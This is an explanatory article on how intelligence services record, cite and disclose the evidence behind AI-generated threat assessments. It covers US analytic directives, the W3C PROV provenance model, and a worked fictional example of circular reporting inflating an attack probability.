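# Traceability and disclosure of evidence behind automated threat assessments in intelligence analysis

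## Automated threat assessments and the evidence behind them

Intelligence services collect and interpret information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible dangers for the people who must act on it, and software now does part of that work. An *automated threat assessment* is a judgment, score or drafted report about a possible threat that software produces, wholly or partly. Its reader usually sees only the result, such as a name near the top of a list, a box around a vehicle in a satellite photograph, or a sentence giving the chance of an attack. The reader usually doesn't see the documents, images and records behind the result, or the operations that turned them into an answer. *Traceability* is the ability to follow a statement in the assessment back through those operations to its original sources. *Disclosure* means showing some of the recorded evidence to a particular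 reader. A service can keep a complete record and disclose almost none of it, and seeing the evidence may or may not improve a reader's judgment.

### What an analyst does

In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles. So they rely on an intelligence service to recruit people with access, take satellite pictures and intercept messages, and on its analysts to interpret what it collects.

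American services have long organised intelligence work as the "intelligence cycle", which *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) divides into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. According to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), analysts look for patterns, form hypotheses, choose between competing interpretations and decide how confident to be. They also have to keep asking how each piece of intelligence came about and how reliable it is, and many of the possible failures in an automated assessment occur at this step.

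Human analysts do not leave a complete record of their reasoning either. In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners building an intelligence team around AI point out that finished reports mostly omit the alternative hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered. They think software could record those steps as they happen. They are describing their own system, which they concede has no long track record yet, but their criticism of ordinary reports does not depend on whether that system works.

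### Four kinds of output

A *risk score* assigns a number or rank to a person. One example is insider-threat detection, which *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists among the AI tools that defence, intelligence and police agencies had deployed or were developing. Such software might examine employees' logins, downloads and travel, then rank the employees for investigators. The evidence consists of the records about one individual and the weight the software gave each record. The records are fairly easy to show, but the weights are harder. By 2024 the FBI was also using AI to prioritise incoming tips, a related task in which the software scores the tip, although a tip often concerns a named person.

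A *detection in imagery* is narrower. The software marks an object in a picture, labels it "missile launcher" and attaches a score such as 0.9. A trained person can check the detection by looking at the same picture. The score, however, can't be read as a 90% chance of being right unless somebody has tested how often detections with that score are correct. To judge whether the launcher is a threat, a person or other software must also work out whose it is and what its crew intends.

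Software may use detections, intercepted messages and location records to produce a *recommended military target*, which includes a proposed action. Such software is a *decision-support system*, which recommends a judgment or action that a person must approve. A person approving a strike on a building needs evidence on whether it is the right building and, separately, whether it is a lawful target, but may have very little time to examine that evidence.

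A *language model's draft report* is prose produced by software that has learned from large quantities of text to produce more text. One page may contain twenty *claims*, which are single statements that a reader can check against evidence. Each claim may rest on different *sources* (the people, documents, records or data items that supplied the information), and some claims may have no source. The page does not show which claims these are. Pfaff warns that such text sounds authoritative and that analysts may give it too much weight.

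Services can also chain these outputs together. An image detection can feed a target recommendation, and a language model can then write the paragraph that a commander reads. Tracing that paragraph back to the photograph requires records from several programs, which may come from different suppliers, and a gap in any one program's records can make the photograph impossible to trace.

### How far services use them in late 2026

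The public record is thin and nearly all American. The best-known item is an April 9, 2026 disclosure by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and described AI "coworkers" that would be built into analysts' software. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

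It is unclear how much of that report the software produced alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took Ellis to mean that no person was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". Defense One reported only that the agency had used AI to generate it. Legal Tech Monitor's write-up of the speech, *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a weaker source than the news stories, credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's human sources. If that is right, the document may have passed on collected information without any analyst's judgment about it, which would make it a smaller milestone. Defense One's story contains nothing about the report's subject, the model behind it, its sources or who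 checked it. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that the CIA has produced such a report, but it does not show whether anyone could trace one back to its evidence.

Semafor reported that the AI coworkers would be in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. In prepared remarks in June, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke of "our widespread adoption of AI" and promised to take "smart risks", but said that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). Grunspan and colleagues, from the CIA's digital innovation staff, outline a possible progression in which officers first verify what the software produces, later work with it as a collaborator, and in the end mostly oversee it. This is a proposal, not agency policy, but it suggests that officers could spend less of their day checking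 individual outputs as the systems improve.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and other signals, announced its own plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects sifting that now takes days or weeks to be "much faster" with AI. Days later, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) described an agency-wide reorganisation in which one of the five new centers would be devoted to AI. Anonymous sources told Matishak that the purpose was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. The agency gave itself 30 days to make the change.

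Speaking about compliance with the law, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba promised in late August that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) quotes the remark in full. However, an analyst can use a system lawfully and still pass on a claim that the evidence does not support.

At the same event, William Adkins, of the agency that runs US spy satellites, said "we don't have enough humans to go through all this", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. If services adopt AI because there is too much for people to read, reviewers can't check the AI by reading everything either. Human review at that scale depends on a trail that lets reviewers go straight to the few documents that matter.

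### Three reports about a port

A fictional case makes the difficulty concrete. A system estimates the chance that a certain armed group will attack a certain port within the next 30 days. Before any new information arrives, its estimate is 10%. This starting figure is the *prior*. Then three reports come in:

- Report A comes from a worker at the port, who says that two members of the group have been asking about the night guards' shifts.
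- Report B comes from a friendly foreign service and describes the same interest in the guards.
- Report C is an article on a local news site, with much the same story.

The system raises its estimate to 75% and drafts a statement that an attack is "likely", a word that an official scale defines as a range of percentages.

The arithmetic is short. A chance of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The system treats each report as three times as probable if an attack is coming as it would be if none were, so each report multiplies the odds by three:

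1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. The estimate was 25% after Report A alone and 50% after Report B.

Multiplying in this way is sound only if each report adds evidence of its own, and two of these reports add none. The foreign service had received Report A in an exchange and sent its contents back in different words, and the journalist had spoken to an official who had read Report A. All three reports therefore rest on one worker's story, which supports a figure of 25% when counted once. But the reports all exist and describe the group's interest in the guards, so someone who checked the citations would find them all correct.

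The service could show a reader four different things about this assessment, and they differ in how well they expose the mistake.

| What the service can show | In the port case | What a careful reader could find |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The text of Reports A, B and C | Three reports that agree, with suspiciously similar details |
| Processing steps | The system translated Report C, searched for duplicates, combined the reports and drafted the sentence | The search for duplicates caught only identical wording, so a paraphrase got through |
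| Intermediate inferences | "The group is studying the guards"; "the three reports are independent"; "each report triples the odds" | The false assumption, written out where somebody can dispute it |
| Uncertainty | The prior of 10%, the result of 75%, and the result under other assumptions | The estimate drops to 25% if the reports share one origin |

The source data, which most people would ask for first, could mislead in this case. A hurried reader who finds the same story in three documents will probably become more confident in the 75% estimate. The figure alone does not help much either, because it reflects uncertainty about whether the attack will happen but not about whether the three reports are independent.

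### The basic terms

*Provenance* is the history of a piece of information, including its origin, the operations on it, and the people or programs that carried them out. For Report B, the history runs from the worker to Report A, then to the foreign service, and then, reworded, back to the system. If the system's record begins at "received from partner service", it is accurate but omits the worker and Report A. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief want every item to carry its source, the system action that surfaced it, and the analyst decisions that affected it. That would help here only if the recorded source included the worker. Services also attach a *source descriptor*, a short account of what makes a source more or less credible, such as "port employee with direct access, no earlier reporting".

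A *log* is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did. In the port case, it might show that the estimate rose from 25% to 50% at 09:03, when Report B arrived, and that an analyst opened Report A at 09:40 but never opened the other two. This helps anyone investigating how the mistake got through, but even a complete log may give no indication that Report B was derived from Report A.

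An *explanation* is the system's own account of why it reached an output, for instance "three separate reports indicate that the group is studying the port's security". *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the displayed evidence or reasoning actually produced the output. This explanation is faithful, because the system did treat the reports as separate, but it is wrong. If the estimate had instead jumped because the word "explosives" appeared in the news article, while the display still pointed to the guards' shifts, the explanation would be unfaithful even if every sentence on the screen were true. The Cipher Brief's practitioners leave judgment to people because they hold that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a dependable record of why it reached a conclusion.

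*Reliance* means acting on a system's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. A port director who tells colleagues that the computer is useless, but doubles the night guard because of the 75%, has relied on it. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones. A probability is wrong if the evidence available at the time doesn't support it. The 75% figure would therefore be wrong even if the group attacked, because the evidence supported only 25%.

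### Who wants to see the evidence

The analyst who receives the draft needs to open the reports and compare them, ideally before the 75% figure becomes fixed in their mind. A reviewer, usually a more senior colleague who must approve the text before release, needs to know which sentences the software wrote and what evidence supports each one. Pfaff recommends that analysts mark the AI's contributions and describe the prompts (the instructions they typed into the model).

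The decision-maker, here the port director or a minister, has perhaps five minutes and does not need a log. The most valuable item for that reader may be a one-line warning that all three reports could come from one person.

Overseers include inspectors general (internal watchdogs with some independence), courts and legislative committees. They become involved later, sometimes years later, and depend on whatever the service kept at the time. The audit logs Pfaff calls for would help them, since the logs are meant to show afterwards when AI-derived judgments led to inaccurate threat assessments. Overseers' findings do not necessarily reach the public. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA finished an evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence in October 2022, but the agencies had released no version of it by March 2024, when the civil-liberties group ACLU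 (2024) was still asking for it.

The person assessed may also have an innocent explanation. One of the two men at the port, for example, may have asked about the guards' shifts because he wanted a job as a guard. He could clear that up quickly, but he will probably never learn that the assessment exists, and showing him the evidence might reveal which worker reported him.

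## What intelligence rules require analysts to cite and keep

US intelligence analysts follow written rules about what they must show readers in a report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issues the main rules as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The two most important directives on sourcing date from 2015, years before language models could draft a report.

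### Judgments and the words for probability

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, sets nine "tradecraft standards" for analytic products. Under four of them, a product should describe the quality of its sources and methods, explain its uncertainties, separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and consider other hypotheses. The other five cover relevance, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and visual presentation. The directive does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so software that ranks ordinary crime tips would probably fall outside it.

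The most exact part of ICD 203 is its probability scale. Analysts who put a likelihood into words must use one of two sets of terms, and each term stands for a range of percentages. The estimates from the port example fit into it like this:

| Chance | First set of terms | Second set of terms | Port estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote | |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable | 10%, before any report |
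| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable | 25%, after Report A |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 50%, after Report B |
| 55–80% | likely | probable | 75%, after Report C |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable | |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain | |

The system's draft therefore uses the correct word for its number, although the number is wrong and the correct one would have made the attack "unlikely". The scale only sets which word goes with each range of probabilities. Those ranges are also wide, so a new report that triples the odds could move an estimate from 56% to 79%, and the published word would still be "likely".

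British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards. It leaves gaps between its bands, so "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" begins at about 55%. Because it also labels 75% "likely" and 25% "unlikely", the British wording would also hide the port mistake.

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's *confidence* in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence of a product, because readers confuse them. An analyst who had doubts about the port reports could write "An attack is likely" and then, in a new sentence, "We have low confidence in this judgment because the reports may share a source."

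That analyst would first have to know about the problem. Under the directive, products should state an assumption explicitly when an argument hinges on it, and should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is false. The argument here hinges on the three port reports being independent, but the software made that assumption without displaying it, so an analyst can't state it. The directive's wording is also weaker here, since products "should" state their assumptions while analysts "must" use the probability terms.

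### Endnotes, descriptors and retention

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, sets the citation rules for types of product that the agencies and ODNI have placed on a central list. To qualify, a product must come from an agency's analytic component, pass that agency's review and go to readers outside the agency. A risk score that stays inside the agency doesn't qualify. The CIA's first AI-generated report may not have qualified either, if Legal Tech Monitor was right that it came from the Directorate of Operations, which is not an analytic office.

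In a covered product, the analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or when a judgment, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote should point to the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. Material that only gives background can go in a separate, optional list.

Each source also needs a source descriptor, preferably in the main text. It may cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that somebody is feeding the source falsehoods. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public material. For secret and diplomatic reports, they must take the descriptor from the report itself, and must flag and justify any substantial change. Those descriptors therefore depend on what the original collector knew and included. If the friendly service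 did not reveal that Report B came from an exchange, the American analyst cannot copy that fact into the descriptor.

A *source summary statement* assesses all the sources together. It should explain which ones matter most to the key judgments and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. It is the only measure in ICD 206 that would lead an analyst to check whether three agreeing reports are independent of one another. The directive "strongly encourage[s]" the statement but does not require it, and states that it becomes more important as the number of sources grows.

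The retention rule is meant for sources that may change or disappear. If an analyst cites a web page, phone call or chat transcript that the agency does not already store systematically, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year. If the judgments in a product are meant to stay valid for a set period, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Read on its own, the second requirement would let an agency discard the sources for a 30-day warning after 30 days. The one-year minimum presumably still applies, but the text is unclear.

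An overseer may arrive after the year is up, but the agency must also keep the finished product, with its citations, as a document of record. An inspector could still find the endnote to Report C long after the news site had deleted the article and the agency had deleted its copy. In an emergency, analysts can issue a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. The port warning covers only 30 days, so analysts could lawfully supply its full citations as late as the day it expires.

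### Citing an AI tool

Neither 2015 directive mentions artificial intelligence. ODNI addressed it on December 2, 2024, in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which explains how to apply ICD 206 to public information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts produce from them. Federal News Network reported that the new standard replaced a 2017 standard ODNI had never made public. The new one is unclassified, partly so that companies and universities can use it.

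The blogger Ervin Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, turned the standard into a checklist. For an AI-assisted source, the analyst documents:

- the name of the tool or system;
- performance measures, such as precision and recall;
- where the training data came from;
- the model version and relevant parameters.

*Precision* is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose software marks 100 missile launchers in a set of photographs, 90 of the marks are right, and the photographs contain 120 launchers. Precision is 90% and recall is 75%. These measures suit a *classifier*, software that sorts items into categories, because people can count its right and wrong answers. Pangea Research's guide to the standard adds the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score at which the analyst accepted a detection. With a lower threshold,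 the software finds more launchers but also produces more false alarms.

When an analyst cites text written by a model, the distinctive item is the prompt. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post on the blog of the data company Babel Street, reproduces a sample source descriptor that consists of the platform's name and a prompt asking for a formal report on the history of Beijing. This shows how the analyst obtained the text but gives almost no information about whether the text is credible, which a source descriptor is supposed to convey. Pangea Research also asks for the model version and any standing instructions, since changing either can change the answer.

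Mason describes the source descriptor as mandatory for every citation. According to Pangea Research, a full assessment needs descriptors, but a daily media summary only needs to identify where each item came from. Software can turn a media summary into something that reads like an assessment, so the looser rule for summaries might then cover text that contains judgments.

The standard also covers data that passes through a reseller, such as a commercial feed that combines posts from several social networks and adds locations and mood scores. Pangea Research reports that the analyst should then cite who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and what the provider changed. Earlier in 2024, ODNI told agencies in its *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) to make reasonable efforts to find out where the data they buy originated and how the seller generated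 and aggregated it.

This rule comes closest to addressing the port problem, but it still falls short. It does not cover Report B, which passed through a second party that reworded it, because a secret report from a foreign service is neither public nor commercial information. Report C is public, so the analyst would have to name the news site behind any aggregator, but not the official whom the journalist interviewed.

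Six weeks after the standard, ODNI issued a directive on AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505. Agencies must be able to audit their AI and must register each model in a central inventory. They must also maintain the traceability of data from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable" and, where relevant, design AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example by a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

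ICD 505 also requires agencies to track "AI provenance", but through the model inventory. An agency could therefore record exactly which model it was running at the port without recording how Report B reached that model. Most of the directive does not apply to unmodified AI that anyone can use for free, so these design rules do not cover a public chatbot.

### The port assessment with its citations

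A compliant endnote has nine elements. For Report B, with invented details, they might be:

| Element in ICD 206 | Entry for Report B |
|---|---|
| Classification of the endnote | Secret |
| Originator | Liaison service of Country Y |
| Unique identifier | Y-2026-0417 |
| Title | "Interest in guard shifts at the port" |
| Date | March 4, 2026 |
| Page | 1 |
| Classification of the extracted information | Secret |
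| Classification of the whole document | Secret |
| Source descriptor | Established partner service; underlying source not named |

Reports A and C would have endnotes of their own. If the analyst also cites the software in the way that the accounts of the 2024 standard describe, a further note might read:

> System H, version 3.2, produced the estimate and drafted the sentence. It ran on default settings with the prompt "Estimate the chance of an attack on the port within 30 days and draft a key judgment." It was trained on licensed text and agency reports up to 2025. In tests, the duplicate search had 96% precision and 71% recall.

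The analyst may not have to write this note, because the 2024 standard concerns public and commercial information and two of the three reports are secret. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard also applies to all-source analysis. Even so, it might not cover a model's work on secret reports.

With both notes, a reader could retrieve all three reports and identify the software that combined them, but wouldn't know that the system started from 10%, tripled the odds for each report, or assumed the reports were independent. The best clue is the recall figure, which shows that the search missed 29 of every 100 duplicates in testing. It could easily have missed a paraphrase, but the reader can't tell from the figure whether it did so here.

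The "most original source" rule would have solved the problem had anyone known the history of the reports, since the analyst would then have cited Report A three times over and noticed. Without that knowledge, each endnote correctly names the earliest document the analyst could find. The optional summary statement would do more:

> All three reports describe the same interest in the guards, and only Report A comes from someone with direct access. We have not established that the other two are independent of Report A. If they are not, the estimate falls to 25%, and an attack is unlikely.

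The three sentences would be more useful to the port director than all the endnotes combined. A person or a better program would have to compare the reports to write those sentences.

### Source, method or author

The rules don't specify what an AI system counts as in a report, and that classification affects what analysts have to cite and how long agencies have to keep it.

Pangea Research reads the 2024 standard as treating AI tools as sources. On this reading, a model's training data corresponds to a human source's access, and its accuracy rate corresponds to that source's record of reliability. ICD 206's definition of a source allows this reading because it includes any parcel of information that "contributes to" or "affects" the basis for analysis. A practical advantage is that the model's output would be cited in an endnote and, if the agency did not already store it, kept for at least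 a year.

The analogy fails because the port worker saw two men asking questions, while the software observed no events. If an analyst cites both Report A and the software's summary of it, one source appears to be two, which repeats the original mistake in the footnotes. Under the "most original source" rule, the analyst should cite the report instead of the summary, which solves the problem when there is a report. But a language model can also state something from its training without any document behind it, and then the analyst can cite only the model.

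Alternatively, the software can be treated as a method, like a statistical calculation. Under ICD 203, products should identify their methodologies as well as their sources. Pfaff's recommendations fit this view best, because marking what the AI contributed, describing the prompts and keeping audit logs all document a procedure. This view also suits the port's 75% figure better, because a reader needs the starting figure and the multiplications. But ICD 206 sets no endnote format or retention period for methods, so an agency that calls its model a method could comply with it without keeping any prompts. Methods should also be repeatable, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently after its supplier updates it.

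In 2024, McMahon listed several kinds of use, including machine translation, which is a processing step, and an internal chat tool that the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built to give analysts better access to public material. A linguist can check a translation against its original, but a chat tool's answer may not have one.

By late 2026, authorship is the harder issue, because the CIA plans to have AI coworkers draft key judgments. ICD 203 expects those sentences to express "analysts' assumptions and judgments", which it distinguishes from underlying information. It has no separate category for an inference that software drew and nobody noticed. Under ICD 505, intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Martin's description of intelligence as delegation supports the same conclusion, since delegation fails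 if the analyst can't answer for the text.

However, readers can't tell whether an analyst or a machine wrote a sentence just from knowing who is accountable for it. An analyst can approve a paragraph, and be fully responsible for it, without being able to explain why it contains the word "likely". Marking the machine's sentences would at least help reviewers see which ones to ask about.

The three labels seem to describe different things that one system does, so an agency can use all three. In the port assessment, the software's calculation needs a description of the method, the sentence it drafted needs a mark of authorship and a responsible analyst, and any fact it supplied from memory needs a citation warning the reader that no document supports it. Treating the whole system as one more source would be easiest to administer, because the endnotes already exist, but it would leave out the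 calculation that went wrong.

### What was still in force in late 2026

On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the companion framework on AI governance and risk management, from which ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices and restrictions on use. If so, those parts of ICD 505 now depend on a document that is no longer in force.

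The rest of ICD 505 may still apply. The directive takes its authority from statutes and an older executive order, and its clauses on traceability, labelling and accountability do not depend on the 2024 framework. The new memorandum called for a replacement governance policy within 90 days, by early September, and told agencies to revise their own rules afterwards. Its published text promises "rigorous oversight" and requires testing, but does not require anyone to trace or cite the evidence behind an output. A classified annex was also due and may add requirements.

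The sourcing rules look more stable. In July 2026, *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list on the Federation of American Scientists' website, still included ICD 203, ICD 206, ICD 505 and the 2024 citation standard. The list marks other directives as withdrawn but not these, which suggests that ODNI had not withdrawn them. It is less reliable on amendments, since it omits later changes to ICD 203 on annual training and on the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. The government's record, *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025), shows that it posted the citation standard in March 2025, two months after the change of administration.

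These documents set requirements for analysts but don't show whether analysts meet them. ICD 203 requires each agency to review its products against the standards and report to ODNI every year, and ODNI prepares findings for Congress, but the directive does not require anyone to publish the results. It is also unclear how such a review would work for AI drafts. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff poses an open research question about how to verify that a language model's summaries meet ICD 203 and remain traceable to their sources.

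## Recording sources and processing steps

The port assessment's endnotes correctly identify all three reports, but an endnote has no field for recording that one report was derived from another. A *provenance graph* records this by linking each output to the inputs, processing steps, and people or programs that produced it.

### The PROV model

W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for such graphs in 2013 under the name PROV. An *entity* in PROV is a thing, such as a report, a photograph or a percentage. An *activity* is something that uses entities or brings new ones into existence, such as translating a report. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. Six relations do most of the work of connecting them:

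| Relation | What it connects | In the port case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it needed | The translation used Report C |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that made it | The translation produced an English text |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier one that contributed to it | Report B drew on Report A |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to a responsible agent | System H did the translation |
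| wasAttributedTo | An entity to a responsible agent | The journalist wrote Report C |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent to another | System H ran on behalf of the agency |

The arrows in a PROV graph run from a result to whatever came before it. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) illustrates this with a blogger who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's crime chart. The blogger follows the arrows from the article to the chart, and then to an employee of a chart company who had combined a government dataset with a list of regions. The newspaper, the company and the government agency each supplied part of the graph. The trail would have stopped at the chart if the company had kept its part private, as intelligence services have good reasons to do with theirs.

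### Building the port graph

The graph is easiest to build from the end:

1. The drafting step generated the sentence "An attack is likely" and used the 75% estimate.
2. The combining step generated the estimate and used the 10% prior, Report A, Report B and an English version of Report C.
3. The translation step generated the English version and used Report C, as the news site had published it that morning.
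4. System H did all three steps on behalf of the agency.

In PROV's notation, part of the second step looks like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(estimate, combine, -)
used(combine, reportA, -)
used(combine, reportB, -)
wasAssociatedWith(combine, systemH, -)
```

System H can write all of these lines automatically, because it did the work. At this point the graph ends in three separate reports and appears to show three sources. The missing lines concern events in which the software took no part:

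```
wasDerivedFrom(reportA, workerAccount)
wasDerivedFrom(reportB, reportA)
wasDerivedFrom(officialRemarks, reportA)
wasDerivedFrom(reportC, officialRemarks)
```

With those four lines added, every path leads to the same worker (each arrow here means "came from"):

```
sentence → 75% estimate → Report A → worker's account
                        → Report B → Report A → worker's account
                        → English text → Report C → official's remarks

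→ Report A → worker's account
```

A program can then count the origins. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for a simplified, fictional intelligence exercise. It works out which sources, classes of information and kinds of analysis each conclusion depends on, and lets users open the provenance of any item on the screen. A program like this would find one human source under the estimate if it had the complete port graph, but with only the graph that System H could build alone, it would find three and repeat the mistake.

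An arrow also doesn't mean that the earlier item supports the later one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, separates what influenced an output from what is evidence for it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. If a stray word in a news story raised the port estimate, a complete graph should include that story, even though it wasn't evidence of an attack.

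### Counting origins instead of reports

System H triples the odds for each report. That three is a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of receiving the report if an attack is planned divided by the chance of receiving it if none is. For several reports, the rule is:

final odds = starting odds × (ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given A) × (ratio for C, given A and B)

System H did not condition each item's likelihood ratio on the evidence the agency already held. The foreign service had Report A and would have sent its contents back whether or not an attack was planned. Once the agency holds Report A, Report B is therefore equally likely to arrive in either case, so its ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The same is true of the article if the official would have talked to the journalist whether or not an attack was planned.

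| Origins behind the three reports | Calculation | Odds | Chance | Official term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | likely |
| Two, if the journalist had found a separate witness | 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | roughly even chance |
| One worker | 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | unlikely |

In practice an analyst may only suspect that reports share an origin, and even a weak suspicion matters a great deal. Suppose the analyst gives a 10% chance that B and C are both copies of A, and a 90% chance that both are independent. An independent report of this kind would turn up 30% of the time if an attack were planned and 10% of the time if not, which keeps the ratio at three. Copies, once made, always turn up. If an attack is planned, the chance of seeing B and C after A is:

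0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.181

If no attack is planned, it is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109

Together, B and C therefore multiply the odds by 0.181/0.109, or about 1.7, instead of 9. The estimate is then about 36%, which is still "unlikely". Three matching reports are much more likely if somebody is copying than if the witnesses are independent, so the match itself is a reason to take the suspicion of copying seriously. The 36% assumes that copies always turn up. If they turned up only half the time, the estimate would be 43%.

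Merging every set of similar reports would be the wrong fix, because similar reports can be independent. Two guards who saw the same two men would give similar accounts, and software that treated those accounts as copies would disregard real corroboration. If the three port reports had been independent, merging them would have lowered a correct 75% to 25%, and the port might have gone without extra guards. Reports can also be partly independent. If the foreign service had checked the story with its own informant before sending it back, Report B would deserve a ratio somewhat above 1.

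### When a commercial feed hides the origin

Suppose that Report C reaches the agency through a commercial news feed, and that two other sites have rewritten the article. The feed delivers three items, each with the feed's own number and time stamp but no field showing which site copied which. In the graph, all three are entities that can be traced back to the feed but no further.

If System H treats each item as independent, it now has five reports:

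1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a 96% chance, or "almost certain". But the evidence is still one worker's story, which supports a chance of only 25%, so buying more data has made the estimate worse.

Tracing the original publishers, as ODNI's 2024 citation standard in effect requires, might reveal the two rewrites but not the official behind the first article. A safer system would mark each item's origin as unknown, instead of assuming a new one, and calculate the estimate twice, once as if the items shared an origin and once as if they didn't. The resulting range, 25% to 96%, is of little use to a port director, but it shows an analyst that the estimate depends almost entirely on where the reports came from, which the analyst can then check before issuing a warning.

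### What the system has to log

System H can't record what the foreign service did, but it can record its own work in full. For a system built on a language model, that means at least the following:

| Item to log | Example from the port | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of each source, with a hash | Report C as it stood at 08:51 | Whether the site later edited the article |
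| Search queries | "armed group port guards" | What the system never looked for |
| Passages retrieved | Two paragraphs of Report C, with relevance scores | What the model had in front of it |
| Passages discarded | A paragraph crediting "an official briefed on the matter" | Whether useful evidence fell below the cut-off |
| Model version | System H 3.2 and the language model inside it | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
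| Settings | Randomness, random seed, relevance cut-off | Whether a rerun uses the same conditions |
| Prompts | The analyst's request and the standing instructions | Whether the wording invited a particular answer |
| Tool calls | Duplicate search on Reports A and B; result "no match" | Whether a check ran, and on what |
| Intermediate outputs | "The reports are independent"; 25%, 50%, 75% | Which assumption moved the number |
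| Human edits | The sentence before and after, with the editor's name | Who wrote the final words |

A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, so a reviewer can use the hash to confirm that a document is the one the system read. A reviewer can't recover a deleted document from its hash, so an agency that keeps only the hash of Report C relies on somebody else to keep the text. Hashes don't help find paraphrases either, since Reports A and B have unrelated hashes.

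Discarded passages are easy to leave out of the record because they had no visible effect on the draft. In this invented case, one of them held Report C's only clue to the common origin. Discarded drafts also matter, because an analyst who dislikes "unlikely" might ask the model to try again until it writes "likely". *VCT* (2026) describes a design for verifiable records of chatbot conversations in which a regenerated answer starts a new branch and the old answer stays in the history.

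Standard names for these fields are only partly settled. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, has names for the search query, the retrieved documents, the standing instructions and the details of a tool call. Its example of retrieved documents gives only an identifier and a score for each, so the snapshot would have to be stored elsewhere. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still labels the format for recording a model call as in development.

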